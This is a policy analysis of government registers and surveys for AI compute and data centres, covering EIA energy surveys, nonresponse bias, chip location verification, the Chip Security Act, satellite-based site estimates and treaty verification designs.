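According to Steptoe, the reports could also have helped the government decide whether to encourage developers to build particular types of model for defence. Mayer Brown expected that the reports might lead to licensing controls. The same answers could therefore have led officials to support the companies or to restrict them, and a company would have had to answer without knowing which.

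President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Bureau had finalized its proposal. This removed the instruction to collect the reports, although the Defense Production Act was a separate legal basis for surveys. In February 2025, xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 operations. Quarterly reports would have been most informative from about then, as more developers passed the threshold. The pilot alone could provide information about only one moment, before most of these training runs.

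### What investors already knew about hedge funds

Researchers have examined a similar question in finance. Many American hedge fund managers had to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission by February 2006 and file a form about their ownership, conflicts of interest and past legal trouble. A court struck down the requirement in June 2006, but researchers could still use the forms as evidence.

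In *Mandatory Disclosure and Operational Risk* (2008), Brown, Goetzmann, Liang and Schwarz compared fund managers who had disclosed legal or regulatory problems with those who had not. The managers with problems also tended to have more conflicts of interest, so the disclosure forms contained signs of risk. But these funds' borrowing and ownership structure suggested that lenders and owners already knew about the risk. It did not seem to affect how other investors moved their money in response to a fund's returns, so they either lacked the information or thought it unimportant.

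The forms therefore seem to have added little for lenders, who had their own ways of investigating a fund, but they may have been more useful to officials, who lacked those means. The problems that Brown and colleagues examined had happened before the managers filed, so the comparison does not show that a form can be used to predict future trouble.

An AI register could produce a similar result. A cloud provider or major investor may already know about a developer's plans when a state official does not, so whether a register such as New York's provides new information depends on who reads it.

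### The emergency survey of bitcoin miners

In 2024 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, tried to survey another group of large computer users: Bitcoin miners, whose computers compete to solve mathematical puzzles and earn new coins. EIA estimated that miners used between 0.6% and 2.3% of American electricity, or 24 to 92 terawatt-hours a year out of about 4,000. The high estimate is nearly four times the low one, and the survey could have settled where in that range the true figure lay.

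On 24 January, EIA asked the White House budget office for emergency permission to collect data without the usual public comments. It argued that a rising bitcoin price could encourage mining during a cold spell, when electricity was already scarce. The office approved the request within days, and EIA ordered 82 companies to report their electricity use every month.

Riot Platforms, a mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, sued on 22 February. According to Baker McKenzie, they argued that EIA had not shown that public harm was likely, because miners are among the first customers to shut down when power is short. *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey* (Rowe, 2024) reported that they also objected to disclosing confidential information and accused the agency of giving in to political pressure.

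A judge temporarily blocked the survey the next day and ordered the government to seal the answers it had received. On 1 March, EIA settled the case by agreeing to withdraw the survey, destroy the data and use the ordinary procedure if it wanted to try again. A lawyer for the miners said that procedure could take a year or longer (Rowe, 2024, *Department of Energy drops emergency survey of Bitcoin miners after legal backlash*).

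The information probably passed the test, since it was new and could have helped grid planners. But EIA lost the data because of how it had collected them. The court did not rule that governments are barred from surveying miners, and a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice argued that EIA clearly had the authority to do so. An agency that wants to observe one industry quickly still has to justify the speed.

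### From 50 data centres to 1,400

EIA took a slower approach to data centres. *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) describes a pilot that asked 50 data centres about their buildings and energy use, as part of a larger survey of commercial buildings. Only 26%, or about 13, responded. EIA also lacked a good list of data centres, and drew its sample from CoStar, a commercial property database. It concluded that reliable statistics would need a better list and the industry's cooperation.

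In March 2026, EIA (2026) began three more voluntary pilots. It identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC area, and asked each to describe at least one site, including its electricity use, energy sources, servers and cooling. EIA used online forms in Texas and Washington state, and interviews in the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC area. Its administrator, Tristan Abbey, called the work a "data exploration exercise", according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data*.

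Abbey wrote to Senator Elizabeth Warren that the fast-track permission EIA was using required participation to be voluntary, and that the pilots would show which questions produced good answers (EIA, 2026). EIA asked for the first replies by May. It planned to finish a second round, in at least three more states, by the end of September, and then to conduct a mandatory national survey.

*Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, presented this as a commitment that she and Senator Josh Hawley had won, although Abbey had written only that EIA "currently" planned to develop such a survey. Warren's office also complained that the pilots covered a fraction of American data centres and let companies report on just one centre.

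EIA proposed the national survey on 27 November 2026, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). It would collect yearly data from data centres whose computing equipment is designed to use at least one megawatt. EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend a total of 12,200 hours on the form, at a cost of about $1.16 million. That is less than nine hours and about $830 per respondent, so the information would not have to be very valuable to justify the expense.

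The proposal leaves open whether companies must respond and does not list the questions. EIA hopes to begin in 2027, after a comment period that ends on 26 January, but still needs the budget office's approval. Voltgrid News found no published results from the 2026 pilots.

A Texas survey shows how much participation can matter. In June 2026, state officials told legislators that fewer than a third of companies had answered questions about their data centres' water and electricity use, and one legislator said that bad data would make for a bad study. *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (Martinez, 2026) reports that the 28 companies that answered described 92 facilities, some not yet built. If 28 was less than a third, the state must have approached more than 84 companies.

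### How missing answers distort the average

Low participation is less harmful if the companies that respond resemble the ones that don't. But a company with high electricity use may be more reluctant to report it. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 of the 196 companies in EIA's pilots answered and their data centres used 30 megawatts on average, while those of the other 96 used 60. An average based only on the responses would then be too low for the whole group.

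| | Companies | Average use | Total use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 100 | 30 MW | 3,000 MW |
| Did not answer | 96 | 60 MW | 5,760 MW |
| All | 196 | 44.7 MW | 8,760 MW |

EIA would see only the first row. If it assumed that the other companies were similar, it would estimate a total of 196 × 30 = 5,880 megawatts, a third below the true figure. The error in the average is the share of companies that did not answer multiplied by the difference between the groups:

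(96 ÷ 196) × (30 − 60) = −14.7 megawatts.

More responses make the average more accurate if they come from companies typical of those that had not responded. If reminders persuaded 40 such companies to respond, the average among respondents would rise to 38.6 megawatts. If 40 unusually small companies responded instead, the average could remain far too low, even though the response rate had risen to 71%.

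A smaller mandatory survey could be more accurate. Suppose EIA chose 40 companies at random and all of them answered. If the companies' electricity use had a standard deviation of 25 megawatts, the survey's average would usually be within about 7 megawatts of the true average. The error in the example's voluntary survey is twice that, even though it has two and a half times as many answers.

If officials know only that each of the 96 missing companies uses between 1 and 200 megawatts, the true average could be anywhere from 16 to 113 megawatts. Officials could narrow that range by finding out even roughly how large those companies are.

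In a survey of 15 AI developers, the individual answers would matter more than the average. If 14 companies described good security and one refused to reply, a 93% response rate would not be very reassuring, because the missing company might be the one whose model weights had been stolen.

*New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026) describes a much tougher bill, which Representative Eugene Vindman introduced in October. It would require data centres to disclose their ownership and their energy and water use to EIA, and they could face fines of up to $1 million a day for missing, incomplete or misleading answers. Such a fine would deter companies from not answering more effectively than the $10,000 in the Commerce Department's proposal, but EIA would still have to recognise a misleading answer.

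The government can also ask electricity companies instead of data centres. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that federal energy regulators approved a proposal for utilities to list customers using 50 megawatts or more in a register, and that Congress passed a bill on 1 December requiring EIA to add computing sites to its existing Form 861. Utilities have less reason than data centres to hide this information, but they cannot see how a customer divides its electricity among different kinds of computing.

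### Who could use the answers?

Officials already had an estimate that data centres used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, or 4.4% of American consumption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). A survey that only confirmed this total would add little. It would be more useful if it showed which kinds of data centre were growing, and where.

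Maksimov (2026) argues in *Information Is Power* that existing company reports cannot answer such questions. Of 13 major operators in a 2024 review, only Google published the electricity use of its AI hardware. Only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres separately from the rest of the company, while Amazon could combine data centres with warehouses and grocery stores in a single figure. Maksimov wants mandatory reports that distinguish electricity used for training from that used for inference.

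Grid operators need this detail because training and inference put different demands on the grid. According to Maksimov, electricity demand during training can jump or fall in less than a second, while demand during inference is steadier and follows users' daily habits. In Virginia, a voltage disturbance caused 60 data centres to switch to their own generators at once, and operators had to cut power production quickly to prevent wider outages. Operators could not have foreseen this from an annual total, because two data centres can use the same amount of electricity in a year and behave very differently in an emergency.

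EIA would publish the results of its new survey only in aggregate, under a law that protects confidential statistics, and this limits who could use them.

| User | Decision | Would yearly national totals help? |
|---|---|---|
| Energy forecaster | How much demand to predict | Yes |
| Grid operator | How much reserve power to keep ready | A little, but it also needs second-by-second data from each site |
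| Senator | Whether a company is keeping its promises about electricity costs | No, because the totals do not identify companies |
| AI regulator | Which developers to examine | No, for the same reason |

Confidentiality may still make the survey more accurate, because a company has less reason to lie if its answers cannot lead to a fine or reach a competitor. But it also prevents other officials from acting on those answers. Senator Warren's office (2026) asked EIA to compare the electricity used by AI servers with that used by ordinary cloud computing, and Warren wants the survey to help hold data centre companies accountable. Published totals could inform a debate about AI's electricity use, but they would not identify a company that had broken a promise.

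The European Union faces a similar trade-off. Since 2024, it has required operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy performance to a European database. That threshold is half of EIA's, so the EU scheme includes many smaller sites. But the EU publishes only combined figures and keeps information about individual data centres confidential. Outsiders can therefore compare countries, but they can't check how efficiently a particular company runs its data centres.

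### Being watched, and being compared

As with registration, companies may change their behaviour because they expect later rules. Steptoe thought they might review their security and testing when they received the Commerce Department's questions. Any resulting improvement in security would be a benefit of the survey, but officials would be too optimistic if they treated the answers as a description of normal practice.

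Questions about test results can have the opposite effect, because a developer that has to report every dangerous ability it discovers may choose easier tests or run fewer of them. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, asked for more extensive reports to give officials a more accurate picture of red-teaming. It also proposed a confidential channel for employees to contact the government. An employee could then report a test that the company had left out.

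Surveying a single group also makes the results hard to interpret. Suppose three of 15 leading developers report that someone tried to steal a model's weights. Officials would learn that theft attempts occur, but they couldn't tell whether a developer's size makes attempts more likely without surveying smaller developers too. If 20 of 100 smaller developers also reported an attempt, the rate would be 20% in both groups.

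Finally, someone has to read the reports and have time to respond. The Commerce Department's proposal was manageable because it covered so few companies. But a description of a model's security is much harder to evaluate than a figure for electricity use, and the Bureau would have needed specialists who could tell whether a company's answer was serious or merely sounded reassuring. The earlier treaties on bank secrecy gave officials a right to information, but it achieved little because they hardly used it.

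### Should governments observe first and regulate later?

The main argument for observing first is that officials who know little about an industry may write bad rules for it, such as a threshold that covers nobody or a requirement to measure something companies cannot measure. EIA's pilots were supposed to catch such impossible measurements before a national survey. Observation also supplies a baseline for judging a later rule. The November 2026 chip rule has no such baseline because its restrictions and monthly reports began together.

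Maksimov cites the 1973 oil crisis as support for collecting data early. The US government had relied on voluntary reports from energy companies, and when shortages began, it could not establish how serious they were. Some Americans doubted that there was a shortage at all. Congress responded by creating new agencies to collect energy data, including the EIA's predecessor. By then, the government had already had to make decisions about fuel without reliable figures.

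The counterargument is that waiting for information can delay regulation while the industry keeps growing, even if nobody intends the delay. Michael Gerrard, a law professor at Columbia University, used this argument to defend the speed of the bitcoin survey. He told Rowe that companies would want to keep running their mines once they had built them, so a government considering controls had to act before there were too many.

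EIA's experience with data centres supports him. It included them in a pilot for its 2018 survey, published the disappointing results in 2021, started new pilots in 2026 and hopes to run a national survey in 2027, which would ask about the previous year. Maksimov cites projections that data centres' share of American electricity will rise from 4.4% in 2023 to between 6.7% and 12% in 2028. If that growth is steady, the share will have grown by 18% to 49% by the time figures are two years old.

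The survey of AI developers was even more vulnerable to delay. The proposal for quarterly reports came a little over ten months after Biden's order, and Trump revoked the order four months later. A scheme that depends on one president may end before it produces much information.

But rushing the bitcoin survey did not work either. EIA abandoned it 37 days after asking for emergency permission, and had to destroy the answers. The ordinary procedure might have taken a year, but it would have given the miners less to challenge in court.

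Governments can write some rules before they have all the facts. If officials would require developers to protect model weights whatever a survey showed, waiting for the survey only leaves the weights unprotected for longer. The right threshold for that requirement, however, depends on how many companies are near it and what they can afford. A legislature could require basic protection immediately and set a date for choosing the threshold, so that a late or incomplete survey would not postpone the decision indefinitely.

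## Can a register be checked against outside evidence?

A register contains only what companies choose to file, even if filing is compulsory. To find missing or false entries, officials need evidence from someone else, such as a chip designer, an electricity company or a former employee.

| Evidence | What it measures | What it misses | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | How many chips a designer supplied, and to whom | Resale, storage, and chips a company makes for itself | Chip designers and distributors, and export officials for some shipments |
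| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Who uses it, and for what | Data centre operators, and officials who audit them |
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling equipment, construction dates | Many small sites, and the owner and user of the chips | Satellite companies, which sell most of the detailed images |
| Permits and power records | Planned generators, electricity supplied | The kind of computing | Local governments and electricity companies |
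| Whistleblowers | What staff know about a site or a shipment | Anything that nobody reports | Employees, and the agency they contact |

### Counting chips

Sales records can show how many chips were supplied to a country without officials having to find any data centres. Suppose chip designers have supplied a country with the equivalent of 1 million H100s, and the registered sites there hold 700,000. Officials then have to account for the other 300,000, some of which may be in storage, in another country or running at an unregistered site. This kind of comparison revealed Megaspeed's 50,000 uncatalogued chips.

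A small percentage error in the sales figure causes a much larger percentage error in the number of missing chips. If the sales figure could be 10% too high or too low, the number of missing chips could be anywhere from 200,000 to 400,000.

Outsiders checking a register have to work with rough totals. Epoch AI built its database of chip sales from financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder. Google installs many of the chips it designs in its own data centres, so there may be no sale to record.

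Export licences are a poor substitute for sales records. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but that none had shipped by then.

### Checking where a chip is

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compares several ways to locate a chip and considers delay-based checks the most promising. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how they work. A trusted server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, which proves its identity cryptographically in its reply. Because nothing travels faster than light, the time the reply takes sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

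Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres round trip, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, which is closer than mainland China. A slow reply is much less informative, because ordinary network delays could also explain it. A fast reply can therefore show that a chip is in the right region, but a slow one only gives officials a reason to investigate.

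Even the best location checks are accurate only to within about 20 miles, according to a CSET estimate relayed by Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). They cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres, and they do not show who is using a chip. A location check could therefore help detect chips smuggled into China, but it would not reveal that a Chinese company is renting a chip that stays in Malaysia.

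On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. It gave no start date and did not say which chips the requirement covers. Nvidia says the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips. Even if they were all B300s, they would equal only about 250,000 H100s by Epoch AI's measure, or less than 2% of Epoch's estimate of the world total at the end of 2025.

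Operators would hold the location data and show it to the Bureau of Industry and Security in audits. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia also plans to keep visiting customers to confirm that its products are where they should be. A sales executive at a company that supplies Nvidia hardware in Malaysia told Martin that he would gladly adopt the tool if it helped his customers get approved, but complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance.

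### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. The committee's text gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that makes this check possible.

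The mechanism can be separate from the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: inspections of facilities, statements by companies, and location signals from the chips themselves. The committee's version did not require companies to add location tracking or a remote off switch, and it let the Department waive some rules to protect American competitiveness. It also required the Department to write rules for reporting unauthorised movements of chips and changes of end user, which would bring the committee's version closer to the register of chips that Grunewald and Fist recommended.

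The Act's value as a check on other records therefore depends on which option the Department chooses. If operators only had to take inventory once a year, a chip could be missing for almost twelve months before anyone noticed. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text calls only for "periodic" audits and that the deadlines are too long. Rehman, who has no legal training, wants random or short-notice visits like those used in nuclear inspections.

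By early December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that leaders of both chambers and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century. Eastland describes the requirement as a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so the Department could apparently still choose between the two.

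In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, though they put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it.

Other evidence favours Foster. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, points to working prototypes on H100 chips. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Nvidia would only need to update the chips' built-in software, and fewer than 500 servers could provide good accuracy worldwide. Nvidia has since required some customers to use its own tool, so it is hard to argue that basic tracking is impossible. But a prototype and a tool for cooperative customers do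 not show how reliable the checks would be against a smuggler. The trade associations want proof at a global scale before any mandate, and the Action Fund replies that such proof is impossible until the technology is deployed.

Another worry is that a tracking feature could give hackers or governments a way into the chip. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an earlier draft of the bill prohibited any feature that would weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process.

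### From a photograph to a number of chips

Large data centres are visible in satellite images. Epoch AI looks for them in these images, permits and company statements, and its *Methodology* describes each step. A modern AI data centre usually has outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation, a combination that is rare in warehouses and factories.

Once Epoch AI has found a site, it counts the cooling units and their fans. It compares them with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and so how much power the computers can use. It then divides that power by the amount each chip needs. For H100s, a server uses about 1.28 kilowatts per chip, and Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment. A site with 100 megawatts of computing power could therefore hold about

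100,000 ÷ 1.45 ≈ 69,000 chips.

Epoch AI's power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For this site, that gives a range of 49,000 to 96,000 chips. The estimate would give officials no reason to doubt an owner who had registered 60,000 chips, but they should probably visit the site if the owner had registered only 10,000.

Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause much bigger errors. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because it had mistaken one type of cooler for another. Some Amazon buildings that can hold tens of thousands of chips have no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI therefore compares several kinds of evidence where it can. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

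Permits can reveal a site's plans before construction is far along. Data centres need pollution permits for their backup generators, and the applications often give the generators' number and size. But plans change, and many local governments, especially outside the United States, do not publish these documents.

Electricity companies know how much power a site uses. Even a fully equipped data centre typically averages 60% to 80% of its power capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, so officials should not treat every shortfall as a sign of missing chips. In the earlier Malaysian example, where the chips needed 10 megawatts and the site used 4, the difference would be large enough to investigate.

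### How much outsiders already see

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, tried to list the world's large AI computing systems from public information. They searched company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and records of notable AI models. To qualify, a system had to be on one campus and, when it began operating, have at least 1% of the leading system's performance. They found about 500 such systems from 2019 to early 2025, but estimate that their list covers only 10% to 20% of total capacity.

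This figure comes from comparing the list with outside estimates of how many chips existed. The list contained about 1.2 million of the estimated 9.6 to 13.1 million chips that designers had produced. Coverage varied widely by chip type and owner. The list included between 20% and 37% of Nvidia's H100s and H200s, but less than 4% of Google's chips and less than 2% of the A800s and H800s that Nvidia designed for China. It included 43% of the chips Meta was thought to own, but only 3% of those thought to belong to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

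Pilz and colleagues believe that the overall distribution in their list is still broadly representative, and they use it to estimate that the United States has 75% of the total and China 15%. Their separate estimate that the list covers 10% to 20% of China's computing capacity, about the same as elsewhere, supports this view. But the list would be a poor guide to the market shares of Google and Meta.

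Companies have little reason to publicise their smaller systems, and Chinese owners may have a reason to stay quiet. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, announcements of Chinese supercomputers often led to American sanctions. Pilz and colleagues think this probably made China more secretive. In 2022, China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers. A voluntary list can therefore become less complete when governments use it to decide whom to sanction.

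Epoch AI's search for physical sites has found a larger share. It began in November 2025 with 13 American data centres that held about 15% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December its estimate was 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, so the sites it has not found could hold from 21% to 70% of the world's AI compute.

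The two projects cover different years and define a site differently, and Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites, so the better coverage does not prove that satellite images work three times as well as announcements. Epoch AI acknowledges that it probably misses many data centres below 100 megawatts, which could add up to a lot of compute. It also often cannot tell who is using a site, because rental agreements are usually secret.

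Other organisations may see more. The consultancy SemiAnalysis uses satellite images in its own model of data centres, but sells the results to companies instead of publishing them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A government could buy this data, and could also use its own satellites and demand utility records.

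### Estimating what is missing from two lists

An independent list does not have to be complete to show how complete a register is. Suppose a register holds 400 sites, an independent list holds 150, and 100 sites appear on both. The register therefore contains two-thirds of the sites on the independent list. If it also contains two-thirds of all sites, the total is

400 × 150 ÷ 100 = 600.

Biologists use the same method to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

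| | On the independent list | Not on it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the register | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Not on the register | 50 | 150 (estimated) | 200 |
| Total | 150 | 450 | 600 |

The lists contain 450 different sites between them, so the method estimates that another 150 have not been found. With lists of this size, chance alone could make the estimated total too high or too low by about 60.

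The method assumes that a site's presence on one list does not affect its chance of being on the other. This is doubtful for data centres, because a large, well-publicised site is likely to be on both lists, while a small site that its owner never mentions may be on neither. Suppose there are another 200 small sites on neither list. The three numbers used in the calculation stay the same, so it still gives 600, although there are 800 sites and the register covers only half of them. The estimate of 600 is therefore closer to a minimum than a best guess.

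Matching errors can push the estimate the other way. If 20 of the 50 apparently unregistered sites are on the register under a subsidiary's name, the true overlap is 120, the estimated total falls to 500, and the register's coverage rises to 80%. Officials should check addresses and owners before accusing anyone of failing to register.

Epoch AI's list of data centres and the list by Pilz and colleagues would be a poor pair for this calculation. Epoch AI maintains both and used its earlier work on computing clusters to find some of the data centres, so the lists overlap partly because one helped to create the other. Chip sales would be a better second source. If the estimated 600 sites could hold only 8 million H100-equivalents and chip designers had supplied 11 million, officials would have reason to suspect that the estimate was too low, even if they could not locate the other sites.

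### What employees can add

An employee can report a site missing from both lists, or tell officials that an entry is false. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* says the Bureau of Industry and Security would have 120 days to set up a secure website for reports, and a credible report would have to lead to a formal investigation within 60 days. The bill would also forbid employers to punish staff for lawful reports. It still needed the House's approval.

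For a $100 million fine, the reward would be $10 million to $30 million. Rewards would be less useful for a simple register, where the fines are small. If New York paid the same 10% to 30% share of its $1,000 daily penalty, someone who exposed a year of non-registration would get between $36,500 and $109,500, which may not be enough to risk a career for. Exposing a company's secret but lawful activity would earn no reward, because there would be no fine.

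### Registers under an international agreement

A national register misses sites in other countries, and foreign governments may not want to share what they know. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI far more capable than people, has proposed a treaty that would address both problems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require each country to place every set of chips with a capacity of more than 16 H100s in a facility declared to an international body. The countries would monitor these facilities together. They would have 120 days to find, count and consolidate the chips, and would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any of them.

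The threshold is far lower than those in existing laws. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two servers. At the utilisation assumed earlier, they could perform about 5.5 × 10^22 operations in a hundred days, so reaching New York's threshold of 10^26 in that time would take about 1,800 such sets. The treaty therefore covers many clusters too small to train a frontier model by themselves. The draft's justification for the threshold is that individuals rarely own this many chips, so it would not affect most private owners.

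But the draft also assumes that governments can find small clusters. Satellite images would be almost useless for this, because two servers draw about 20 kilowatts and Epoch AI starts to miss many sites below 100 megawatts, roughly 5,000 times as much. If 1% of the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 were in clusters of 20, there would be 7,500 such clusters. Officials would have to trace them through sales records, which may not show where older chips are now.

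The draft cites two arms control treaties as precedents. Countries listed their largest warships under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, and the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons under START I in 1991. These treaties show that rivals can agree to share an inventory. They are weaker evidence that a chip register would be complete, because warships and missiles are large, few in number and owned by governments, while chips are small and mostly belong to companies.

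*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mainly covers checks on large-scale AI at big sites and leaves small clusters to other methods. It proposes six layers of verification. One uses features built into the chips, others use separate equipment, and the rest rely on people, including whistleblowers. Inspectors might record the data traffic between chips, measure the chips' power use with sensors, or rerun part of the declared work to see whether they get the same result.

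Inspectors can detect false declarations by repeating even a small sample of the declared work. If 5% of the work were false and inspectors repeated 50 randomly chosen pieces, they would have a 92% chance of finding at least one false piece. This assumes they could reproduce honest work exactly, which is difficult because AI chips can give slightly different results each time. The paper has an appendix on this problem for inference.

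Having several layers also protects against the failure of any one of them. If each of six independent layers had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. But this calculation has the same weakness as the two-list estimate. Equipment attached to declared chips provides no information about an undeclared site, so only some of the layers would work there, chiefly reports from people who know about the site.

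Companies already measure power and network traffic, and researchers have demonstrated location checks on real chips, but a system for rival governments would have to work even if the data centre's owner did not want it to. The paper devotes a chapter to unsolved problems. The draft treaty's inventory is still a proposal, so there is no evidence on how many chips governments could find in 120 days.

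The chip industry's objections to the Chip Security Act would apply more strongly to either proposal. An occasional inventory could satisfy the Act, while the treaty suggests that inspectors might have to be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Inspectors who repeat a company's work need access to some of its code and data, which may be worth billions of dollars or have military uses. The paper on verification discusses how to store this material, but a government would still have to trust the arrangement before letting a rival's inspectors in.

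## Is it better to cover one class or everyone?

A government can ask a few AI companies for a lot of information or many companies for a little. Covering more companies makes it harder for activity to move to ones the government doesn't monitor, but it also makes many companies spend time on reports that may not be needed.

### Three designs

Under a narrow scheme, only the largest developers or compute providers report, but they report in detail on their training runs, security and tests. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for quarterly reports would have worked this way.

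Under a light register, every large user of compute would report a few facts, such as its name, its owners and how much compute it used last year. Officials would know who is active and roughly on what scale, but not what any model can do.

A tiered scheme combines the two approaches. The largest companies have full duties, everyone else is on the light register, and inspectors check a random sample of the smaller companies each year. New York's law has two tiers of duties, but only companies in the upper tier have to register.

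### How much each design would observe

If a class carries out C units of the relevant activity, and shares m and h of it move away or are hidden, the scheme observes

C(1 − m − h).

Suppose companies do 100 units of work and nobody hides anything. Under a narrow scheme, 15 companies that do 80 units must register, and 10% of their work moves elsewhere, so the regulator observes 80 × 0.9 = 72 units. Under a wide scheme, 300 companies that do 98 units must register, and only 2% of their work moves because there are few places left to go, so the regulator observes 98 × 0.98, or about 96 units. The wide scheme adds 24 observed units and 285 registrants.

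Most of that gain comes from the 18 units of activity that the 285 smaller companies were already doing before either scheme began, rather than from displacement. Another 8 units are activity that would have left the narrow class, and the wide scheme itself loses 2 units.

| Share that leaves the narrow class | Narrow scheme observes | Wide scheme observes | Gain from breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 96 | 16 |
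| 10% | 72 | 96 | 24 |
| 40% | 48 | 96 | 48 |

If 40% left the narrow class, the wide scheme would observe twice as much as the narrow one. These shares are invented because the declines measured in tax havens are a poor guide to AI.

The wide scheme could lose its advantage if its registrants hid enough of their activity. An agency with 300 registrants has less time to check each one, so more of them might file false figures. If nobody in the narrow class hid anything and 10% of its activity moved outside the class, the wide scheme would still observe more unless its registrants hid about a quarter of their activity.

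The formula also counts every unit of compute equally, but a safety regulator cares less about a unit used to rank advertisements than about one used to train a frontier model. The 24 extra units could therefore be worth much less than the 72, or more if they include a dangerous project.

### What companies and agencies would spend

The Commerce Department published estimates for both of its 2024 proposals. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the quarterly reports on AI models and clusters to take all new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's work.

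The proposal on cloud customers was much broader. Companies would have spent about 245,000 hours learning about the rule and setting up customer checks, according to the Federal Register (2024). They would then have spent about 84,000 hours updating and certifying the checks, and about 127,000 on foreign resellers and reports. These totals assume roughly 700 to 900 companies, depending on the task.

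| Scheme | Companies | Hours | Estimated cost to companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's reports on AI models and clusters | 0 to 15 | 5,000 a year | No separate figure |
| Commerce's checks on cloud customers | 25 to 1,837 | 245,000 to start, then 84,000 and 127,000 | $277,000 to $171.7 million a year |
| The Energy Information Administration's data centre survey | 1,400 | 12,200 a year | $1.16 million a year |

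The cost range for the cloud checks is weaker evidence against covering more companies than it seems. The upper estimate is about 620 times the lower one, but it also assumes more work for each company, such as ten times as many new accounts and three updates a year instead of one. In the lower estimate, 20 of the 25 companies do most of the work, at an average of about $13,800 each. At that average, covering all 1,837 companies would cost about $25 million. The remaining $146 million of the upper estimate comes mainly from the heavier workload.

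The Department's estimate of the government's own cost contains an error. It assumed that two employees would each spend ten hours on each of 500 notifications, at $102.30 an hour. That comes to $1,023,000, but the notice gives $409,200. If an employee works about 2,000 hours a year, the work would require five full-time staff, but the stated total would pay for only two.

### When breadth is worth its cost

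We can apply these figures to the hypothetical classes of 15 and 300 companies. Full duties take 333 hours per company, by the Bureau's estimate. A light filing takes nine hours, about as long as the Energy Information Administration expects for its survey.

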